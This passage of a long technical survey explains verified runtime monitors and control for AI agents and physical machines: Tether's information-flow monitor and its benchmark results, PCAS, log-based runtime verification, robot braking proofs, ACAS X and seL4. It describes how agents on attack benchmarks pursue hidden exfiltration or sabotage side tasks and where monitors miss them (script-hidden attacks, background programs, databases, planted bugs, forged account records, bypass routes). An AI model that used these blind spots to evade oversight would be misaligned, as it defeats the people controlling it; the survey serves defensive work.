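                   data that starts as Sensitive reaches only local hosts
                   and the application's own services.
```

The claim about the context's label has a short proof by induction, much like the one for the refund total. Reading a file and receiving data from the network are the only actions that can raise *T*, and the policy denies both if the source is Secret. Every label combined into *T* is therefore Sensitive or below, and combining two such labels with ⊔ never gives Secret.

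The claim about data is more useful because the claim about labels can be true even when the agent reads a secret. Suppose a mistake in the copy rule made Tether label every copy Public. The agent could copy a Secret file and read the copy, and the context's label would never rise above Sensitive. To rule this out, Sistla and colleagues define the flow of data without referring to labels, so the proof has to show that the labels correctly track where the data has gone.

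A language model wrote the proofs and Lean checked them, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning. People still need to read the statements of the invariants. All seven invariants are prohibitions, so only experiments can show whether the 24 rules leave the agent able to work.

The proofs also have an unusually direct connection to the running program, because Tether's prototype executes the Lean definitions themselves. Cedar's developers instead test a Rust engine against a Lean model. Sistla and colleagues suggest that a faster version of Tether could follow Cedar's approach, which would make the connection less direct.

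### The part without a proof

Every theorem about Tether starts from a list of abstract actions. If Isolate leaves the copy out of that list, the report keeps its Public label, the monitor correctly allows the upload, and the inventory leaves the company.

Nobody has proved that Isolate infers the right actions. Its developers instead tested it by fuzzing, running it on many randomly generated inputs. Over three versions of Tether, the share of attacks that succeeded in testing fell from 40% to 0%. The faults that Sistla and colleagues describe were in Isolate, so the theorems about the monitor presumably already held when 40% of the attacks succeeded.

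The proofs also take the starting labels as given. These labels come from patterns in file names, such as one that marks cloud credential files as Secret. In the experiments, the default label is Public and Trusted. Suppose an employee saved a second copy of the inventory last year as `old/list.csv`, and no pattern matches that name. Tether would let the agent upload the file even if Isolate tracked it perfectly. Making Sensitive the default would prevent this, but the agent would then have trouble sending anything anywhere.

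Isolate is also a prototype. It decrypts secure web traffic only for the simulated servers in the experiments, and strace slowed those experiments considerably. Sistla and colleagues name existing tools that could solve both problems.

### 344 attacks out of 344

The evaluation used recordings of coding agents from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. Each recording, or trajectory, shows an agent working on an ordinary software task, in some cases with a harmful side task as well. The team replayed the trajectories through Tether and through Auto Mode, the language-model monitor in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, here running Claude Sonnet 5:

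| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless trajectories blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Auto Mode never detected attacks hidden inside scripts, and it sometimes gave different answers for the same trajectory. With Tether's policy in its instructions, it raised fewer false alarms but missed more attacks, partly because it was inconsistent about which hosts the policy permitted. The gap between the monitors depends heavily on the benchmark. On LinuxArena, Auto Mode with Tether's policy missed 2 of 145 attacks and blocked 1.7% of harmless trajectories, while Tether blocked 5.0%. The other 35 attacks that Auto Mode missed with this policy were all in MonitoringBenchHonest.

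Tether's perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the team developed the policy partly on benchmark trajectories. A language model proposed rules and the team tried them on these trajectories, repeating this until the policy satisfied the invariants without blocking too much harmless work. The team set each task's labels without using information about the attacks, which reduces the problem, but a policy tuned on a benchmark will usually do better there than elsewhere. Even if Tether missed none of 344 new, independent attacks, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate would be 0.9%.

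Most of the 74 false alarms are debatable. In 50 of them, the agent edited a protected file that the task hadn't mentioned, for example while installing software, and in 7 it contacted a host that the task hadn't declared. Sistla and colleagues think Tether was right to deny these actions. If so, only 17 are real mistakes, or 1.1% of the harmless trajectories. These 17 came from reads of sensitive files by commands such as `grep -r`, which opens every file in a folder to search it. System calls alone don't show whether anything from a file appears in the output, so Tether treats all those files as read and then blocks later actions.

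### What "in scope" leaves out

The 344 attacks are those in which every action ran in the foreground and Tether could model it. This excludes attacks that leave programs running in the background, because strace stops when the foreground command ends. It also excludes attacks that use databases, because Tether has no labels for the contents of a table. The team also left out trajectories it couldn't replay, such as those that needed an outside service it couldn't imitate.

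Other attacks fall outside Tether's scope because the harm depends on what the data means. If an agent is asked to repair a payment program and plants a bug in it instead, its system calls can be identical to those of an honest repair. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of trajectories in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena require a judgement about meaning, which they say no formal runtime monitor can make.

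These percentages appear to be shares of the replayable trajectories that remain after removing the in-scope ones, and Sistla and colleagues give no counts. The share of all trajectories that a formal monitor couldn't judge may therefore be a good deal lower, but the published figures aren't enough to calculate it.

A stricter policy that forbids background programs and databases could intercept another 36.3% of trajectories in MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5% in LinuxArena. It would block them or ask the user, without determining whether they were harmful. Sistla and colleagues don't report how many harmless trajectories this policy would stop. The number could be large in LinuxArena, which simulates live applications made up of several services, because ordinary work on such applications often involves a database.

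Because of this scope, the comparison with Auto Mode also leaves out planted bugs that Tether can't detect, some of which a language model might recognise. The two kinds of monitor fail on different attacks, so running both would probably catch more than either alone.

### How many blocks would be real attacks

About a fifth of the in-scope trajectories contain an attack. In ordinary use, attacks should be much rarer, so a far larger share of Tether's blocks would be false alarms. Suppose that one trajectory in 10,000 is an attack and that Tether performs as well as it did on the benchmarks:

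```
attacks blocked                =      1 × 100%    =  1
harmless trajectories blocked  =  9,999 × 4.7%    ≈  470
share of blocks that are real  =  1 / (1 + 470)   ≈  0.2%
```

In the calculation, Tether already catches every attack, so better detection can't raise the share of its blocks that are real attacks. Auto Mode with Tether's policy would have a slightly higher share, 0.25%, although it misses about one attack in nine. If only the 17 mistakes from file reads count as false alarms, Tether's share rises to about 0.9%. For half of its blocks to be real attacks, its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

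How much these false alarms matter depends on what happens after a block. If an employee has to review each one, he'll see around 470 harmless cases for every attack, and he may well be approving them by habit when the attack arrives. If Tether denies the action and lets the agent continue, nobody has to spot the attack, but about one harmless task in 21 runs into a block. Some agents would find a permitted way to finish, but the replays can't show how often, because a recorded agent can't change its behaviour after a denial.

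### What a monitor can enforce

Some policies cannot be enforced by any monitor of this kind, however good its information. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) characterises the policies that a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a program as it runs. They are all safety properties, which means that any run that breaks the policy does so at a definite point, and nothing afterwards can repair it. "Never upload the inventory" is a safety property. Basin and colleagues (2012) point out that access rules that depend on history are too, such as a rule that requires an approval before a payment.

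The slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* list two features of such monitors that explain the limit. A monitor rejects a run based on what has happened so far, and accepts a run based on that run alone.

The restriction to what has happened so far rules out liveness properties, which require something to happen eventually. Suppose a shop requires every customer to get a reply eventually. However long a customer has waited, the agent could still reply later, so no finite record of its actions breaks the rule, and the monitor never has a reason to block anything. A one-hour deadline would make the rule a safety property, but the monitor still couldn't enforce it by blocking actions, because that wouldn't keep the hour from running out.

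The restriction to a single run rules out non-interference, the requirement that outsiders observe the same behaviour whatever a secret file contains. If an agent uploads "all servers normal", a record of that run doesn't show whether the agent would have uploaded something else if the secret file had contained something different. Checking that requires comparing runs, so non-interference is a hyperproperty, a property of a set of runs instead of a single one.

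A monitor can enforce a stricter safety property in its place, and Tether roughly does so. After the agent has read a sensitive file, Tether's policy blocks uploads to outside hosts, even if the content is unrelated to the file. Information can also escape through an agent's choices, such as whether it sends a message, and Sistla and colleagues say that Tether can't guarantee control of these implicit flows.

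Schneider's monitors can only stop the program. *More Enforceable Security Policies* describes monitors that can also suppress one action while the program continues, or insert actions. Monitors that can do both are called edit automata, and they can enforce some policies that aren't safety properties. For example, if every payment must eventually have an entry in the accounts, an edit automaton could hold back a payment until the agent writes the entry, or write the entry itself.

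Tether suppresses actions and lets the agent continue, but its developers claim only safety properties for it. Even an edit automaton needs a way to determine which action to insert. It could send a standard apology to a customer who has waited too long for a reply, but it couldn't answer the customer's question.

### Tracking messages instead of files

PCAS applies the same idea of tracking data to messages and tool calls. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, introduced it under that name and later renamed it FORGE. PCAS builds a graph in which each event points to the later events that depend on it. Its policies are written in a language based on Datalog, a logic language in which a rule can refer to itself:

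```
Tainted(x)  if x is untrusted input
Tainted(x)  if x depends on y and Tainted(y)
Deny(a)     if a sends data outside and Tainted(a) and HasSecret(a)
```

Because the second rule refers to itself, it covers chains of any length, just as Tether's labels do. Unlike Tether, PCAS gets its facts from code inserted where the agent's software calls the language model, runs tools or makes web requests. Decisions took a median of less than a millisecond in the team's customer-service tests, but PCAS doesn't observe a program that opens its own network connection. The monitor itself also has no machine-checked proof.

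A language model's next message depends on everything in its context, so one untrusted document can taint all the agent's later actions. The team measured how much this limits an agent by running two policies in the same monitor on AgentDojo. With a policy based on labels for the whole context, the agent completed only 33.2% of its ordinary tasks. It completed 62.5% with a policy that traces where each argument of a call came from, which can allow a payment to an account the user named even after the agent has read a stranger's email. This finer policy was only slightly less secure, with attacks succeeding 0.9% of the time instead of 0.6%. Tether similarly avoids tainting the context when it copies one file's label directly to another file.

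Denials can help an agent finish its work because PCAS explains them. In simulated airline customer service, the average success rate of three language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rose from 74.7% to 81.5% with the monitor in place.

### A verified monitor with a poor record of events

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested what monitors can detect from the logs that existing benchmarks provide. Without running an agent, they checked recorded runs against five general rules, each requiring approval before a type of risky action, such as a deletion or a payment. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo and 71.8% of the attacks in STAC, a set of 483 attacks, each spread over several tool calls. They also flagged 29.3% of the harmless AgentDojo runs (36 of 123).

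The team ran the STAC logs through three monitoring programs, including VeriMon, whose developers proved it correct in the proof assistant Isabelle, and MonPoly, which is unverified. All three flagged the same 347 attacks. The proof is still useful because MonPoly might give different results from VeriMon on another log, but verification did not reduce the false alarms.

The false alarms came largely from the logs. In AgentDojo, the user gives only one instruction, at the start, so the agent has no chance to ask for approval later. A rule that requires approval before a payment therefore flags every payment, and a simple list of risky tool names would give the same result. In τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, however, 52.5% of the recorded runs contain the user's permission before the agent changes anything.

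Rules that use more of the history worked better. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the team replaced the general payment rule with one that flags a payment only if the receiving account is missing from the customer's earlier records. The share of harmless runs flagged fell from 44% to 24%, but the share of successful attacks flagged also fell, from 79.2% to 70%.

This rule depends on a record that an attacker may influence. A single planted line that resembled an account record made the monitor accept the attacker's account in 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. Kekatos and colleagues then changed the rule to trust a record only if it answered a lookup the agent had made. After that, none of the planted lines worked, and the rule flagged as many attacks and as many harmless runs as before. The change protects the monitor from forged text, but not from a lookup tool that returns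 false data.

### Where Tether's guarantee ends

In Tether's prototype, the second and third conditions depend on much the same software. The Lean definition of the policy language is also the program that makes the decisions. If Lean's checker, compiler and runtime work correctly, the engine therefore follows the rules and matches what the team proved. The proof is closer to the running code than in any other engine discussed so far.

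The seven invariants help meet the first condition, that the rules express what people meant. If a mistake in one of the 24 rules let Secret data reach an outside host, the proof would fail. The proof would still succeed if a sensitive file were missing its label, because the invariants hold for any starting labels.

Tether depends on Isolate for the fourth condition, that the facts are true, but Isolate has not been proven correct. PocketFlow's loop needs few facts but assumes that the agent has no other way to act. Tether runs any program the agent starts inside the sandbox, so the fifth condition, that every action passes through the check, is much easier to satisfy for general tools. However, background programs need the stricter rules, and Isolate has to infer correctly what arbitrary software did with its data.

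Tether assumes the sixth condition. Its developers exclude attacks on the operating-system kernel and escapes from the sandbox, either of which could let the agent change files or use the network without any check.

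## Verified safety monitors for vehicles, aircraft and robots

A monitor for a physical machine needs a safe action of its own, such as braking, and has to take over while that action can still prevent a collision. When Tether blocks an upload, the file stays where it is and no harm follows. But if a vehicle's monitor only rejects an instruction to accelerate, the vehicle keeps rolling towards whatever is in front of it. Schneider's monitors can only halt a program, so they would leave the vehicle rolling with nobody in control.

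The Simplex architecture, which comes from work by Seto and colleagues in the 1990s, combines a main controller, a backup controller and a monitor. Aviation engineers usually call it run-time assurance. The main controller operates the vehicle and may be far too complicated to verify. The backup does something simple, like stopping. The monitor checks each command from the main controller and switches to the backup if the command could lead to a state from which the backup can't keep the vehicle safe. The proof has to cover only the monitor and the backup, so the main controller can be a neural network.

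### Room to stop

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, worked out when a robot may safely accelerate. Suppose a robot drives at speed *v* towards a wall at distance *d*. It can accelerate at up to *A* and brake at *B*, and up to *e* seconds may pass before the next check. In the worst case, it accelerates for the whole interval and only then brakes:

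```
distance covered in the interval:   ev + Ae²/2
speed at the end of it:             v + Ae
braking distance from that speed:   (v + Ae)²/2B  =  v²/2B + (A/B)(ev + Ae²/2)
```

The gap must be larger than the two distances together:

```
d  >  v²/2B + (A/B + 1)(Ae²/2 + ev)
```

At 10 m/s, with *A* = 2 m/s², *B* = 5 m/s² and a check every 0.1 seconds, the robot needs 10 m to brake from its present speed and another 1.4 m for the interval, or 11.4 m in total.

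The condition restricts only acceleration, so the robot can always brake as a fallback, without passing a check. The proof shows that *d* stays above *v*²/2*B*, the distance needed to stop, whatever the robot does. If it is standing still, neither distance changes. If it brakes for *t* seconds, it uses up *vt* − *Bt*²/2 metres of the gap, and its stopping distance shrinks by the same amount. If it accelerates, the condition ensures that it will still have room to stop. By induction, the robot never reaches the wall. Mitsch and colleagues proved this in KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, which combine a computer's separate decisions with continuous motion. Their proof also covers robots that steer along curves.

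*A*, *B* and *e* are symbols, so the theorem holds for all their values, but the monitor must be given the right ones for the robot. Suppose rain halves the robot's braking to 2.5 m/s². Stopping from 10 m/s then takes 20 m, even if the robot brakes immediately. A monitor that still uses 5 m/s² will let the robot accelerate with 11.5 m left, and the robot will hit the wall at about 7.2 m/s. With the correct value, the monitor would have required 21.8 m. The crash doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the robot can brake at the rate the monitor uses.

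A cautious designer could always assume a wet road. The robot would then keep almost twice the distance it needs in dry weather, but that distance would still be too short on ice.

Safety is harder to define when obstacles move. Mitsch and colleagues assume only that an obstacle's speed has a known limit. If people may approach at up to 2 m/s, the required gap in the example grows to 15.7 m. The guarantee also gets weaker, because a robot can't prevent someone from walking into it. "Passive safety" requires the robot to be stationary during any collision, but allows it to stop in a bad place, such as just round a blind corner. "Passive friendly safety" also requires the robot to leave others enough room to stop, so it depends on assumptions about their brakes and reaction times.

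Mitsch and colleagues also proved that robots can reach waypoints and get through intersections while staying safe, so their safety doesn't depend on never moving.

### Testing whether the model still fits

In *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Platzer (2019) jokingly illustrates the problem with wrong models by noting that proving a file called `bouncing-ball.kyx` safe and renaming it `car.kyx` doesn't make any car safer. His model doesn't fit real balls either, since it assumes that a ball loses no speed when it bounces.

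ModelPlex, which Mitsch and Platzer developed, addresses this by deriving a test from the formal model that the machine can run on its own sensor readings. One cycle of the robot's model, for motion in a straight line, looks like this:

```
control:   set a to −B
           or, if v = 0, set a to 0
           or, if d > v²/2B + (A/B + 1)(Ae²/2 + ev), set a to A
motion:    for some time t ≤ e, v changes at rate a and d at rate −v,
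           with v never below 0
```

ModelPlex asks whether any run of this program leads from the old readings to the new ones. It then removes the program step by step. A choice between branches becomes "or", a condition joins its branch with "and", an assignment becomes an equation, and the motion becomes the solution of its differential equation. What remains is arithmetic, in which ⁺ marks a new value:

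```
control test:   a⁺ = −B
                or (v = 0 and a⁺ = 0)
                or (a⁺ = A and d > v²/2B + (A/B + 1)(Ae²/2 + ev))

motion test:    0 ≤ t ≤ e  and  v⁺ = v + at  and  v⁺ ≥ 0
                and  d⁺ = d − vt − at²/2
```

KeYmaera X, the successor to KeYmaera, produces runtime tests together with proofs that they are correct. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study of safety rules for self-driving cars, explains how these tests work with an offline safety proof. The offline proof shows that every state the model can reach is safe. If the test passes while the car is running, the model could have reached the car's actual state, so that state is safe too.

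The control test runs before the command reaches the motors, so the monitor can replace a bad command with braking. The motion test can only check motion that has already happened. On the wet road, the model predicts that 0.1 seconds of braking will slow the robot to 9.5 m/s, but the sensors measure 9.75 m/s, so the test fails. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains that such a test detects a violation as early as possible, and that a fallback at that moment would work in the model. But the robot is already braking as hard as it can, and the model no longer describes its brakes. The warning would help only if it came earlier, such as from a short brake test far from any obstacle.

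Real sensors are also never exact, so a usable test must allow some error, and the 2018 work extends ModelPlex to uncertain measurements. But if the robot's test tolerated speed errors of 0.3 m/s, it would miss the discrepancy of 0.25 m/s, both in the first interval and in every later one, because each test starts from fresh readings.

### From real numbers to machine code

ModelPlex's tests use real numbers with unlimited precision, which no processor can handle. In the first example, the exact threshold is 11.414 m. A program that rounds this to 11.4 m would let the robot accelerate with 11.405 m left, 9 mm less than it needs. Even this small error means the theorem no longer covers the program.

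*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) is a chain of tools that extends a safety proof from a model to machine code. It starts with a model proved safe in KeYmaera X and generates a program that checks and corrects the commands of an unverified controller. The program also raises an alarm when the physical behaviour departs from the model. Proofs in the proof assistants Isabelle and HOL4 connect the program's real-number tests to machine arithmetic. The compiler for the CakeML programming language, which has also been proved correct, then translates the result into machine code. AuthV2's team had only tests and human review at the equivalent step. Bohrer and colleagues ran the finished program on an ordinary commercial robot.

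Relying on a KeYmaera X proof still means trusting the prover's core and the outside solvers it uses. The essential core has fewer than 2,000 lines, and Bohrer and colleagues checked the prover's logic in Isabelle, but Platzer explains that KeYmaera X calls Mathematica or Z3 to decide formulas about real numbers. Users can avoid trusting those solvers, but in practice only for problems of moderate size.

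### Collision advice for aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X, a family of systems that warn pilots of an impending collision. The version for large aircraft tells the pilot to climb or descend, for example. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) describes how this advice comes from numeric tables that an optimisation program computes in advance. The tables have far too many entries for anyone to read.

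Jeannin and colleagues (2017) approached the tables from outside. They described the region in which each advisory is safe, proved that following advice from that region prevents a collision, and then compared the region with what the system advises. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the form of the theorem. In words:

```
if     the starting conditions hold and the current advisory is safe
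then   however often this cycle repeats:
           choose a new advisory that is safe, or keep the old one
           the pilot accelerates towards the advised rate
           both aircraft move
       the aircraft never collide
```

Whether the advice is safe depends on how the pilot responds. Suppose two aircraft at the same height will pass in 12 seconds and must be at least 100 feet apart. The system advises one pilot to climb at 25 feet per second, and the pilot accelerates upward at 8 feet per second squared until reaching that rate. A pilot who reacts after 5 seconds will have climbed about 136 feet when the aircraft pass, but one who reacts after 8 seconds will have climbed only about 61 feet. The advice is the same in both cases, but only the faster pilot satisfies the theorem's assumption about the pilot's response.

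Jeannin and colleagues compared their safe regions with a version of ACAS X still under development and found encounters where the system's advice fell outside them. These counterexamples gave the developers particular entries to investigate that simulation might have missed. The counterexamples would not necessarily have led to collisions, because in the first version of the theorem an advisory counts as safe only if the pilot will never need another one, while the real system can issue new advice as the encounter develops.

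The safe region has two definitions. The first requires the aircraft to stay far enough apart at every future time, which suits a proof but is awkward to evaluate for each table entry. The second is an explicit formula. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* treats replacing one with the other as a refactoring, a change to how a system is written that should preserve its behaviour, and shows how the safety proof carries over. This is useful because engineers constantly revise their models, and repairing proofs can take a lot of work, as AuthV2's team found. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) extends the work to games, in which the other aircraft makes its own choices.

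### When the controller is a neural network

The 2019 study of neural networks also tried to verify the controller itself, using two open-source systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X, with neural networks in place of the tables. Checking a network's answers one at a time reveals little about a whole encounter, so the method computes a set containing every position the aircraft could reach. If that set includes no near-collision, the system is safe, provided that the aircraft move as assumed. Both systems passed, but the result applies to those particular networks, so anyone who retrains them has to repeat the analysis.

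A proof about a monitor still holds after the system it monitors is retrained. Platzer describes work with Fulton that puts a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error, inside a verified monitor. The learner can try any action the monitor allows. They also studied how to steer a system back towards safety after it leaves the conditions that the model describes well.

A newer approach, the neural certificate, uses AI to find the proof. In *Safeguarded AI*, a research plan from May 2026, Ammann describes a certificate as a compact mathematical object that implies a property and is much easier to check than to find. For the robot, the certificate is the quantity *d* − *v*²/2*B*, because showing that it never reaches zero proves that the robot never hits the wall. Nobody can write such a quantity by hand for a large neural controller, so researchers train a second network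 to produce one, and a small trusted program checks it. Ammann hopes to use such certificates for systems such as a neural network that keeps a power grid stable. She also describes systems with a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller, which is the Simplex design with a certificate for the whole system.

The braking condition also applies to a robot whose commands come from a language model, but the time between checks becomes important. If the model takes two seconds to produce each command and the monitor runs only when a command arrives, then *e* = 2 and the robot at 10 m/s needs 43.6 m of clear space instead of 11.4 m. It would rarely be able to move indoors. The monitor should therefore run in its own fast loop and interrupt commands while the robot is carrying them out, unlike a gateway that checks each tool call once.

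### Guaranteed safety and its critics

Some researchers want to extend this kind of proof to nearly everything a powerful AI might do. Tegmark and Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They proposed drones that will not fly and DNA synthesis machines that will not run without a proof of safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework with three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in that model. The robot is a small example of this framework. Its world model is the equation of motion, its specification is that *d* stays above zero, and its verifier is KeYmaera.

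In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described extracting an algorithm for addition from a neural network, rewriting it in Python and proving in Dafny that it adds any numbers correctly. He concluded that governments should ban artificial general intelligence (AGI) that lacks at least a quantitative safety bound, as they ban the sale of drugs without one. The experiment is a neat way of turning an opaque network into code that people can check, but it relies on an agreed definition of addition, and nobody has a comparable definition of "harmless" for a drone.

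Critics mostly accept the logic but dispute the world models. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, a model would have to predict what it does inside human bodies. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* compared this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and noted that the function of much human RNA is still unknown. Even a perfect model would have to start from measurements of the particular body. If researchers need AGI to build such models, the proofs will come too late to prevent the danger they were meant to address. A customer who receives a proof about a synthesis machine must also check that his own machine matches the one described in the proof.

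Omohundro has replied that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. He points out that physicists have a complete theory of everyday matter and that engineering disciplines have their own formal models and rules for safe design. But nobody can calculate the behaviour of a cell, or even a tyre, from that theory, and engineers' models depend on approximations fitted to experiments. Omohundro has also described his aim more modestly than the 2023 proposals suggest, saying he wants software, cryptography and hardware that can withstand attacks by AI. The critic of formal verification quoted above also broadly supports building verified software, but doesn't accept it as a substitute for making AI itself safe.

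The braking example helps show where the two sides disagree. The proof requires only a lower bound on braking, which engineers can measure, and a safe action that is always available, so it holds even though nobody can predict exactly how a tyre will grip a wet road. Power grids and medical pumps may have similar bounds. A synthesis machine always has a safe action, because it can refuse an order, but nobody knows which few measurements would establish a limit on the harm from a new sequence. Its makers could still prove something narrower, such as that the machine never produces a sequence on a list of known pathogens. That would be useful, but it wouldn't stop a terrorist from obtaining a new virus.

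### ARIA changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to this research through a programme that Dalrymple designed. The original plan, from early 2024, was to demonstrate advanced AI working under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

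In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled an £18 million competition to develop specialised machine learning for the Safeguarded AI programme because general AI models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. His leading idea for a demonstration had become a formally verified firewall. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that the £18 million has gone to tools for modelling and proof, and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The first applications are in cybersecurity. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invites proposals, from September 2026, for security software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team will attack each resulting system.

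Neither Dalrymple nor Ammann gave the difficulty of modelling the world as a reason for the new order of work, and Ammann still plans to move on to energy, transport and medical devices. But the new order fits the critics' argument fairly well, because a formal model can match a program much more closely than it can match a body or a city. Ammann also treats it as an open research question how an outsider, such as a customer, can tell that a proof is about the system in front of them.

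### What the six conditions look like on the road

These monitors do unusually well on the second and third conditions. KeYmaera X proves that the monitor allows only safe commands, the liveness proofs show that a robot can still reach a destination, and VeriPhy carries the safety proof down to machine code. For ACAS X, the theorem covers regions of safe advice, and only a comparison connects it to the system's tables.

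The first condition is that the rule matches what people meant, and meeting it requires deciding which collisions count as the robot's fault. Passive safety and passive friendly safety assign fault differently, and a mathematician can't choose between them for the public.

Most of the remaining risk is that the fourth condition fails and the facts are not true. Unlike the policy engines, ModelPlex tests some of those facts while the machine runs. For example, it can detect brakes that are weaker than those in the model. But if a robot's sensors miss a glass door, ModelPlex can't detect the error, because the robot's speed and its distance from the wall behind the door will keep matching the predictions until it hits the glass.

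The fifth condition requires every command to the motors to pass through the monitor, so a service port that drives them directly would violate it. The sixth covers the brakes, the processor and any operating system beneath the monitor. If another program on the same computer overwrites the stored value of *B*, the monitor's logic will still run correctly, but it will use the wrong braking distance.

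## A verified kernel beneath the checker: seL4

The refund checker has the same weakness as the robot's monitor, whose braking value another program could overwrite. Its $500 cap depends on a running total in the computer's memory, and an agent that can reset the total to zero can spend the $500 again. An agent that can reach the payment service some other way can bypass the checker. Even a correct checker therefore needs the operating system to prevent other programs from altering it and to give the agent no other route to the network or to the file that holds the payment key.

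Both depend on the kernel, the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's most privileged mode. A fault there can undo every protection above it. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines of code, and mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines. The seL4 kernel has only 10,000 to 12,000 because it is a microkernel, which leaves file systems, network software and device drivers to ordinary programs outside it. By the same rule of thumb, it would still contain 10 to 36 bugs. Its developers therefore set out to prove that the code meets its specification.

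### A refund agent with one way to pay

In seL4, a program can use an object only if it holds a capability for it. A capability is a reference to one object, such as a page of memory or a communication channel, together with certain rights to use it. The kernel keeps each program's capabilities in a protected table, so an agent can't invent one. The shop could divide its refund system like this:

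```
agent:             own memory
                   channel to the checker
                   channel to the model relay

checker:           own memory, with the rules and the running total
                   channel to the payment program

payment program:   own memory, with the payment key
                   channel to the network driver

model relay:       own memory
                   channel to the network driver
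```

To request a refund, the agent asks the kernel to send a message using the second entry in the agent's table. The kernel finds the checker's channel there and delivers the message. If the checker allows the refund, it calls the payment program. The agent can't call the payment program itself because its table has no entry for that program.

An agent that needs ordinary software can run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own copy of Linux. A general shell tool made PocketFlow's guarantee almost empty, but the agent can use one here because every command stays within the virtual machine's capabilities.

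Many agents need a network connection to reach a language model on another company's servers. The model relay provides that connection and forwards messages only to that company. Data can also leave through the relay, so the shop has to trust the relay to check the address and the company to protect whatever the agent sends.

Mainstream operating systems usually grant a program access based on which user it is running for. This allows "confused deputy" attacks, in which a program with few rights gets a program with more rights to misuse them. Suppose a logging program has permission to write to the checker's settings file, and it writes to whatever file its caller names. If the agent names the settings file, the write succeeds because the system checks the logging program's permissions rather than the agent's. With capabilities, the agent would have to hand over a capability for the file,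 and it doesn't have one.

The kernel can also attach a fixed tag to each channel, so the checker can identify which program sent a message. In AWS's service, a caller could reset a limit by supplying a new session ID. An agent on seL4 couldn't change its tag, so the checker could keep one total for that agent across all its sessions.

A verified kernel doesn't protect against bugs in the checker itself. If the agent and the checker share memory for long messages, the agent could write a request for $50 and change it to $5,000 after the check. To prevent this, the checker has to copy the request before checking it and use only the copy.

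### From the specification to the C code

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) proves in Isabelle that the kernel's C code refines its abstract specification. The proof has two stages, with a more detailed executable specification in between. For example, the abstract specification lets the scheduler choose any program that is ready to run next. The executable specification fixes how the scheduler chooses, and the C code implements that method efficiently.

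| Layer | Size | Proof that it refines the layer above |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines of Isabelle | |
| Executable specification | 13,000 lines of Isabelle | 110,000 lines, 8 person-years |
| C code | 8,700 lines | 55,000 lines, under 3 person-years |

Including supporting libraries, the proof came to 200,000 lines. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C, leaving out the 1,200 that start the kernel.

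In the formal model, user programs can change the memory available to them in any way. The proof therefore covers malicious programs, much as the PocketFlow proof covers every action an AI could return. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, loops forever or follows an invalid pointer, whatever arguments an agent sends it.

Most of the work in the first stage went into proving more than 150 invariants. Some concern the reuse of memory. Suppose the agent gives up a page of memory and the checker later stores its running total there. An old capability for that page would let the agent reset the total. The proof shows that the kernel always makes sure no such capability remains before it reuses the page.

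Before the second stage began, students had used the kernel in several projects, and a port to another processor was under way. That work had exposed 16 defects in the code. The proof exposed another 144, mostly typing errors, misreadings of the specification and incomplete updates. For example, the hardware returned 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was active, but one line of the kernel checked for zero instead. Many of these simple mistakes could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole. The first stage had also led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, roughly half of them to fix bugs.

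The proof specific to seL4 took 11 person-years, and the team spent another 9 on tools and research that others could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel took only 2.2. Slides from NICTA (2009), the Australian research centre where the team worked, put the project's cost at $6 million. They compare this with $87 million for certifying a kernel of that size to a high commercial standard, based on an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 a line.

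Verifying later changes can take little work or a great deal. One new system call took a day to write and less than a person-week to prove. A new kind of single-use capability changed under 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify, because it broke assumptions throughout the proof. This is a good reason to put the effort into a kernel, which can stay the same even if the shop changes its refund rules every week, and which other companies can use too.

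### From C to machine code

As with AuthV2, a proof about the source code still depends on the compiler. Heiser notes that the team's compiler, GCC, has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and that C is ambiguous in places. GCC might resolve an ambiguity differently from the proof.

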